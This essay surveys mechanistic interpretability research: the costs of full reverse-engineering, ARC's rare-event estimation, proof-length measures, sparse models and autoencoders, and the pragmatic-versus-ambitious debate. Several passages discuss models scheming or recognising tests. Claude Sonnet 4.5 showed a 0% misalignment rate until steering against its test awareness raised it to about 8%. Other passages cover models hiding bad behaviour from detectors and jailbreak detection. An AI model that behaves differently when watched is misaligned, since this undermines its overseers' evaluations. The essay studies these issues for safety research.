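If mechanisms work independently, researchers can study them one at a time, and doubling the number of mechanisms only about doubles the work. Interactions make the work grow faster. Suppose that removing a set of neurons and measuring the effect takes one second. Testing each of 3,200 neurons individually then takes less than an hour, but testing every pair takes 59 days, because there are 5,118,400 pairs. For larger sets, there are soon too many combinations to test them all, as there are for the attention heads of GPT-2.

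Neurons' direct contributions to the logits add up, but that does not make the neurons independent in this sense, because whether a neuron is active depends on everything it reads from earlier layers. An analyst can therefore measure direct contributions easily and still have most of the explaining to do.

An account of many mechanisms can be much shorter when they share structure, as with the Othello patterns that one rule of the game generates. A thousand independent mechanisms of this kind could be easier to explain than forty that all change one another's behaviour, since those forty form about a trillion combinations.

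Language models contain some mechanisms whose effects simply add up and others that interact. The effects of the two routes by which a year influences a recalled fact add up almost exactly, while the attention heads that complete the sentence about Mary and John change their behavior strongly when others among them are removed. There is good evidence that models use many mechanisms, but this alone implies only that researchers have a long list of tasks. Showing that full reconstruction is impractical also requires evidence that the mechanisms interact or that no short rule generates them.

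### When rare mechanisms matter

A researcher who wants to know how a model usually adds can ignore a mechanism that operates on one prompt in a million. An explanation that leaves it out would still cover 99.9999% of prompts, and no average measure of faithfulness would show the omission. But on a service that answers a billion prompts a day, the same mechanism would operate about a thousand times daily.

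Whether that matters depends on what the mechanism does. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that compressing a model into its core features loses its handling of unusual cases. They point out that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to deduce how networks behave from their weights, argues that understanding a network's structure can help with rare events in particular. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical output that is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which gives $10^{-18}$. This would take about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe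 directly would take about $10^{18}$. The general idea has some experimental support. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling does.

But the estimate in ARC's example is only as accurate as our knowledge of the structure. If an undiscovered mechanism caused all three conditions at once on one prompt in a billion, the true probability would be at least a billion times higher than the estimate. A mechanism that contributes nothing to ordinary performance can therefore be the most important one to find for this kind of estimate.

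That creates a difficulty for any method that decides what to explain by its effect on performance. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the example of scheming, in which a model behaves well in training while secretly pursuing other aims. Scheming need not affect the model's performance, but the method would have to explain it reliably without spending effort on countless other things that do not affect performance either. Leaving out rare mechanisms is therefore harmless when explaining typical behaviour, but not when trying to rule out rare bad behaviour.

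### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Judging whether full reconstruction is impractical requires a measure of the effort involved. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses the length of a proof. If researchers understand how a model works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input.

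Researchers trained 151 small transformers to identify the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. In a sequence such as 7, 12, 49, 50, the head therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and most of the rest to 49.

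A proof in this study consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The table compares three of the 102 proof strategies.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
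| Nothing about the mechanism; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also the rule that attention rises with the size of the number | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |

For the proof in the middle row, Gross and colleagues showed that they had to check only simplified sequences with at most three different numbers, because if the model is right on the simplified versions of a sequence, it must be right on the sequence itself. For the last row, they avoided even these checks by treating all numbers well below the largest one alike and assuming the worst case for them.

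They also estimated how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the values still needed to specify the model's behaviour. Without any explanation, the count is $2^{30}$, one logit for each of the 64 possible answers on each input. The explanations behind the other two proofs reduce this to about $2^{14}$ and $2^{13}$. Shorter proofs generally left fewer values unexplained, which supports using proof length as a measure of understanding.

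The shortest proof guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%, although the model's real accuracy is the same in every row. The explanation was slightly wrong about the model, and a proof has to allow for the most accuracy that the unexplained part could take away. When the explanation matched a model's attention weights more closely, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

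Worst-case bounds become looser as the number of unexplained parts grows. Suppose 100 unexplained neurons each add or subtract 0.1 logits. If their signs are unrelated, their effects mostly cancel and typically shift the answer by about 1 logit. Without an explanation of why they cancel, an analyst has to allow for a shift of 10 logits. The analyst therefore cannot prove that a correct answer with a lead of 5 logits is safe, even though it is safe in practice.

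Gross and colleagues met this problem when they simplified several of the attention head's weight matrices separately. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. If so, the many weak contributions in a language model would take a lot of work to account for, even if each were easy to describe.

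Most explanations don't need to meet as strict a standard as proof, though. An engineer may be satisfied to know that errors usually cancel, without ruling out every case in which they might not. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest requiring only a well-founded estimate of the typical case instead of a worst-case guarantee.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC uses such a relaxed standard. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest network that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC failed to understand that one to the same degree.

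ARC defines explaining a network as deducing its accuracy from its weights, without generalising from sample runs. Its practical test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. A stricter test, which defines full understanding, counts bits of surprise. A check adds one bit if its result had a one-in-two chance, and two bits if it had a one-in-four chance. Any remaining surprise about the real accuracy also counts. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights.

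The simplest worked example has ten parameters. It is a recurrent network, which reads its input one number at a time and updates a few hidden neurons after each. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to say which is the second-largest, meaning the smaller one. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. The difference between its two logits always has the form

$$a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive but take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of these regions, the network answers correctly as long as the right one of the two coefficients is larger. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the correct answer changes, so there the coefficients have to be almost equal. ARC found that they agree to about one part in 2,048.

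Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, the four comparisons took 4, and the two near-equalities took 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training. ARC could also deduce the error rate of one in 13,000 from a handful of calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

Going through the regions one by one does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

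The network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time, using 16 hidden neurons. ARC could explain some of them. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes over the previous sum of the two, and neuron 4 takes the new input minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. With the inputs 3, 5 and 4, this gives:

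| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three more neurons build on this pair, and two of them calculate a maximum with one input left out. This helps because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is missing. ARC used the idea to design its own network, which has 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy, but it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to its own design. Most of the trained network's remaining 11 neurons have dense connections to the others, and the approximations become less accurate for the more complex neurons. Readers who took up the problem have found patterns in the activations of more neurons, but these patterns are not yet an estimate deduced from the weights. ARC would regard even matching random sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

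This is strong evidence that discovery and testing take a lot of work, since a language model has billions of parameters. But the figure of 32 depends on ARC's standard as well as on the size of the network. The modular-addition network is thousands of times larger, and researchers described its algorithm well enough to predict its answers. ARC knows of that work and still considers the field far from fully understanding the *AlgZoo* models by ARC's standard. That standard doesn't require the explanation to be readable, so it doesn't measure whether people understand the explanation.

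ARC has since succeeded with much larger networks whose weights are random. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, or about 328,000 weights. The method follows an approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer and calculates the average output from it, without ever running the network. In some cases, it was as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It could sometimes also estimate, with an error below 30%, the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with about the same amount of computation.

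The method works because activations in a wide random network stay close to a bell curve. Training makes them depart from that curve in specific ways, and ARC cannot yet determine which departures to follow. ARC and the platform AIcrowd have opened a contest to improve the estimates, with prizes of at least $100,000, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* also limits it to random networks. By this standard, a random network with 328,000 weights is easier to analyse than a trained one with 432, so the difficulty comes more from what training puts into the weights than from how many there are.

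### What AI systems can take over

People did most of the work described so far, and AI systems could greatly reduce the labor involved. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, so its explanations could be checked against the correct ones. They told the agent which parts belonged to the circuit. For each part, the agent examined the activations, proposed a role, and designed and ran an intervention to test its proposal. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent tried again.

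The agents used four language models from early 2026 or before. The best agent put 79% of the parts into the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The top success rate for identifying a circuit's overall task was 83%. The agents did worse at describing single parts in detail, with a top score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. These circuits were also tiny, averaging two parts. On a ten-part circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, one agent explained eight parts correctly.

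Other systems automate related steps. *S^3martCirc* (2026) searches for a circuit and interprets its parts together, using each process to inform the other, instead of running them in sequence. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that find features, test competing explanations of them, and leave a record that people can inspect. The agents' explanations were better than labels produced in a single attempt.

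Newer models would probably do better still, so discovery is likely to take much less labour. The amount of computation needed is still an obstacle. Barez and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and leading models are far larger.

AI agents help less with testing, because they can run many more experiments than people can but not a trillion combinations. They also have to choose the right experiments, and Khan and colleagues found most of the failures at this step. The stronger models usually proposed sensible roles, but then planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed or left the question unanswered. The researchers also had to exclude the circuit for sentences about Mary and John from their benchmark, because an agent might remember the published explanation instead of discovering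 it.

Most circuits in real language models have no known correct explanation against which to check a proposed one. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog favours automating research where a benchmark can measure success. It cites the argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard for people to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets mistakes through. Barez and colleagues add that a single model used to generate explanations can repeat the same error in everything it analyses, whereas human researchers are at least somewhat independent of one another.

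They suggest that people check a random sample of the explanations, for instance 5%. This is a good way to estimate how often the explanations are wrong, but a poor way to find a few serious mistakes. If three of 3,200 explanations are dangerously wrong, a 5% sample will miss all three about 86% of the time.

Automation doesn't necessarily shorten the account, either. An AI system might discover that a thousand rules follow from one, but if no such pattern exists, it can only write out the thousand rules faster. A reader would then have to rely on summaries or ask another AI system what the account implies. That could be useful, but the reader would be relying on the system instead of understanding the network themselves.

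ARC accepts this consequence. It believes that networks are generally too complex for people to understand fully, and it allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how the network behaves. This avoids the difficulty of human understanding, but because people need not be able to understand the explanation, even complete success would not be a full reconstruction in the sense of the first premise. It might still provide what many people want from one, such as a reliable estimate of how often a model will do something catastrophic.

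### Fundamental barrier or unfinished work

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that more than a decade of research has produced excitement but almost no lasting returns. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers worked intensively for months to find the parts responsible for a single task, but these parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

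The example shows how much work discovery and testing took at the time. It is weaker evidence about the future, particularly if AI systems can do months of work in days. The claim of almost no returns also seems too harsh if it refers to understanding, because researchers have a largely successful account of modular addition and partial accounts of arithmetic and factual recall. It is more plausible if it refers to practical benefits, which the two authors mainly care about.

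Barez and colleagues are more hopeful. They acknowledge that explanations are often incomplete, scale poorly and do not guarantee control over a model, but they call these open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. Their main reason is that researchers are working on better units of analysis, faster searches and more reliable interventions, but ongoing work does not show that the problems can be solved. Elsewhere in the survey, they suggest that the incompleteness may be fundamental, because translating a network into a causal account that people can read always loses information.

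Their survey also includes a good example of how much work testing takes. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covers both. All three teams worked carefully on networks far simpler than a language model, so a complete account of a language model would need repeated revision as well as a large initial effort.

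In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, in the sense that one could in principle calculate its behaviour from its structure. But the author gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network was. The author estimates ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary at about 10%. That estimate is for explanations that only an algorithm has to read, and the chance can only be lower if people must also understand them.

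## Partial explanations, simpler models and the dispute over aims

Some researchers have responded to these difficulties by explaining only part of a model. Others train models that are easier to interpret, or look for better ways to divide an existing model into parts. Some no longer aim for a complete explanation.

### Leaving part of a model sealed

An analyst can treat any part of a model as a black box, recording its inputs and outputs without explaining how it works inside, and study the rest of the model. Google DeepMind's researchers suggested doing this for the layers where Pythia looks up an athlete's sport.

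Treating part of a network as a black box is safest when the analyst can test every input. The first account of the modular-addition network in effect did this with the MLP layer, which did little harm because the researchers could check every input. In a language model, the analyst can only test a sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all produce the expected output, the analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't rule out a component that behaves differently after one rare phrase.

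The description also has to cover every output that the rest of the model uses. Suppose an analyst describes some layers as supplying an athlete's sport, but those layers also signal whether the prompt looks like a safety test. The analyst could correctly explain how later layers name the sport and still miss the more important signal. Sealing a unit is therefore reasonable for studying how the model uses a fact but a poor choice for checking whether the model contains anything dangerous, because the danger could be inside the unit.

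### Training models with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, and many of these connections may do nothing useful. Superposition can also produce a large weight between two features that never occur together. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses these "interference weights" and the hope that removing them would leave a sparse model people can read.

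Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models to have few connections. After each training step, the OpenAI researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. The circuits consisted of very small parts, such as single neurons or single channels of an attention head. The algorithm fixed every part outside the circuit at its average over the whole training distribution. This is stricter than averaging over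 prompts for one task, because it also removes whatever those prompts have in common.

In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It does this in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend, so the last position attends to the opening mark.
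3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive signal raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative signal raises that of a single mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, or dense, model with the same training loss. Deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not compensate.

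Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. A long list lowers the average, which can fool the model. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. Among 50 tokens they average only 0.04, so the model writes one. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that the real model would fail on long lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Few explanations of arithmetic or factual recall have allowed anyone to predict mistakes on new inputs.

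Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train special models as a downside of the approach, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

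The tasks were also easy, and the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working out each one by hand. They were optimistic that someone could have found the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but they were not optimistic about the bracket circuit, whose six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Sparse weights might make it easier to see how a model stores an athlete's sport, but such facts would still have to be listed one by one because they follow no rule.

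In a first attempt to apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal to the value for a single mark, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridge can evidently reach the dense model's representation of the kind of quotation mark, but the dense model could still use that information through a much more complicated circuit than the sparse model's.

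### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the work on short stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked readable. But the pruning algorithm could also find a circuit for a task that made no sense. In this task, the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", but use "is" if the sentence was about a man. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he".

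Some parts also behaved differently once the rest of the model was gone. One attention head normally attended strongly to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that were strong on names and weak elsewhere.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The pruning algorithm used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The researcher ran the algorithm 100 times, and 77 circuits reached the target loss. Many of these took the opposite of the second person's gender, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those same-gender sentences right, so it could not have been using that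 rule.

These results are a serious problem for the pruning algorithm, but not necessarily for sparse training. The researcher set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which the researcher thought might have given more faithful circuits. Those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes just to choose between "she" and "he".

Researchers can also examine the sparse weights directly, without pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the dense models tested.

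### Dividing the weights into better parts

One commenter on the pruning results had seen similar failures in work on parameter decomposition, and recommended letting an adversary choose which of the discarded parts to delete. Parameter decomposition starts with an ordinary trained model and splits its weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

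$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}.$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent. Given an input vector $x$, it computes the dot product $V_c \cdot x$ and outputs $U_c$ multiplied by the result. A subcomponent can therefore read from and write to any direction, whereas the architecture fixes the boundaries between neurons. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

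There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any input. A second network estimates which ones the model needs, and they test whether the others can be removed, fully or partly, in any combination. They cannot try every combination, so they try random ones and use an optimiser, called the adversary, to look for the most damaging.

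Removing everything at once is not enough, because opposing effects can cancel out. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to an answer's logit and B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so an analyst might conclude that neither matters. But the adversary can remove B alone, which raises the logit by 3, so the method has to count both as necessary. This gives the method a way to deal with opposing parts, such as GPT-2's negative name movers.

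The same requirement allows analysts to combine explanations. If one prompt requires the subcomponents in set $S_1$ and another requires those in $S_2$, a model containing both sets should answer both prompts correctly, because the extra subcomponents do not interfere. Without this requirement, an analyst could invent a separate subcomponent to produce the right output for each training prompt. The result would match the model perfectly on those prompts without explaining anything about it.

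Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents in place.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
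|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones intact, others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an estimated importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss. By this measure, using the 205 pieces loses a lot of performance, even though the typical probability of the right token falls only from 6.7% to 5.3%.

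The decomposition reduces how much an analyst has to consider at once, because a single token position uses only about 2% of the subcomponents. It does not shorten the description of the whole model. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with a total of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 of them contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices.

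The adversary also remains a problem. After it had optimised for 20 steps, the damaged model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means they are identical. After 320 steps, the difference was 40. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most 10.8, so damaging some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces can make the predictions much worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want perfect robustness, because an adversary can exploit random noise that has nothing to do with how the model works, but they acknowledge that they do not know how much is enough for explanations to combine reliably.

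They did use the method to trace how the model chooses possessive pronouns and closes brackets, and they changed its predictions of emoticons by manually editing one subcomponent. But these explanations are incomplete too, because the graphs show which subcomponents influence one another but not how the subcomponents' signals combine inside the neurons.

A later paper, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), decomposes a somewhat larger model, GPT-2 small, splitting all 72 of its weight matrices into 442,368 components. It recovers parts of the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, and deleting one pair of components from the weights greatly weakened the attention pattern of an S-inhibition head. The paper acknowledges that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by extracting only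 the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. This suits an engineer who wants to explain a specific behaviour, but it misses mechanisms that the chosen data never activate.

It isn't clear that replacing neurons is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features, the most popular alternative.

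### What sparse autoencoders could and could not do

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its simplest form, it turns an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths $f$ and then back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + c.$$

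A sparse autoencoder is trained to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the numbers in $f$ at zero. Researchers hoped that the features would be the variables the model actually uses. The transcoders in circuit tracing are a variant of the same idea.

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the learned ones, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting users' harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests that looked harmful.

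An ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the activations, was almost perfect on the new examples. A detector based on a single learned feature could not fit the training data. A detector based on about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ also did worse on the new examples, so the autoencoder had probably thrown away relevant information. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants a full reconstruction, because an account written entirely in terms of the autoencoder's features would then miss something the original activations contain. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended.

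The autoencoder was more helpful when the researchers didn't know what to look for. Its features revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, and the researchers then removed those differences. Even this advantage may be small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to look for such patterns and for poor data, and got similar results.

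Google DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon them. Anthropic's researchers seem more positive. In June's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presented a new variant.

### Google DeepMind gives up on completeness

In December 2025, the same team announced a broader change of strategy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and was instead trying to solve problems that bear directly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks.

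The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It listed superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders among the obstacles. Current models also do much of their work over long conversations and with external tools, so an explanation of one pass through the network covers less of what matters. The team acknowledged some progress on models built to be interpretable, but saw no sign that they would become cheap enough to use at the scale of the leading models.

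Its best example of what partial understanding can achieve came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users. The measured rate was 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the activations during the tests. The rate rose to about 8%.

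They did this without knowing how the model recognised tests or chose its behaviour. Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that years of ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for this problem. The example is impressive, but researchers who change a model's activations also have to check that the change itself did not cause the bad behaviour.

Google DeepMind now recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a long-term goal. Examples include removing a model's awareness of being tested and predicting which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team tries simple methods first and develops complicated ones only if those fail. It wants research to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five.

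The team argues that one more researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical tasks, but it does not claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop working on it. The essay *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* makes a related case for combining imperfect methods. A method that sometimes misses deception is still useful if it catches cases that others miss.

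### The defence of the ambitious aim

Leo Gao, the first author of the paper on sparse weights, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking personally and not for OpenAI. Gao compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A programmer who can inspect the running program often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Such inspection matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is scheming or that it is well behaved.

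The second argument is that if researchers know a safety method works but not why, they cannot tell when it will fail on a future model. For example, subtracting a vector from Claude's activations might fail on a successor that represents tests differently, and researchers might not notice. Knowing how the method works could at least help them anticipate the failure.

Gao also thinks that progress in ambitious research is measurable. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with those predicted by its explanation, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and see how much the model's performance drops. By the strictest such measures, every existing method scores zero. Gao pointed out that the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 for sentences about Mary and John had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not explain the MLP layers. The sparse models handle tasks of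 roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favors the sparse models, because researchers trained them to be readable and GPT-2 was not trained that way.

In the comments, one reader objected that no version of the ambitious goal is both attainable and distinctive. If a person must be able to answer any question about the model, the goal is hopeless because nobody can hold that much detail in mind. A second version gives the person more time for each question, but they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. A third version requires only an approximate argument that is more reliable than practical methods. The reader had once been more hopeful about this version, but thought that self-repair and negative heads made it hard in practice as well as in theory. The reader also asked why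 the goal shouldn't be called pragmatic if only this version remains.

The objection is strong against current methods. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies between prompts, so an analyst cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment. But self-repair and opposing heads are mechanisms that an explanation could include. Parameter decomposition already requires analysts to count opposing parts as necessary, but it fails against a determined adversary and so is still far from fully meeting that requirement. The reader also supported most of the research Gao described and thought the two might not disagree much about what to do.

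Another commenter also argued for ambition, because developers who use a detector to decide how to train a model may end up with a model that hides its bad behaviour from the detector. Understanding the cause of the behaviour would let them correct it directly, and might be harder to evade. This commenter considered a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Google DeepMind's emphasis on two to five years would favour different projects even if everyone agreed on how well today's methods work.

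The two sides also disagree about how to measure progress. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its success on practical tasks, like any other research, while Gao wants to judge it by how accurately an explanation describes the model. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* describes a case where these standards could give different results. Some researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained model might report that the other model was reasoning about being tested when the activations contain no such information. It could still do well on a practical task, so doing well would not show that its explanations were true.

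According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, the company reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, researchers could monitor a good deal of Claude's reasoning without explaining the automatic processing. However, that processing probably includes mechanisms like the ones Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, which were missing from the model's description of its method.
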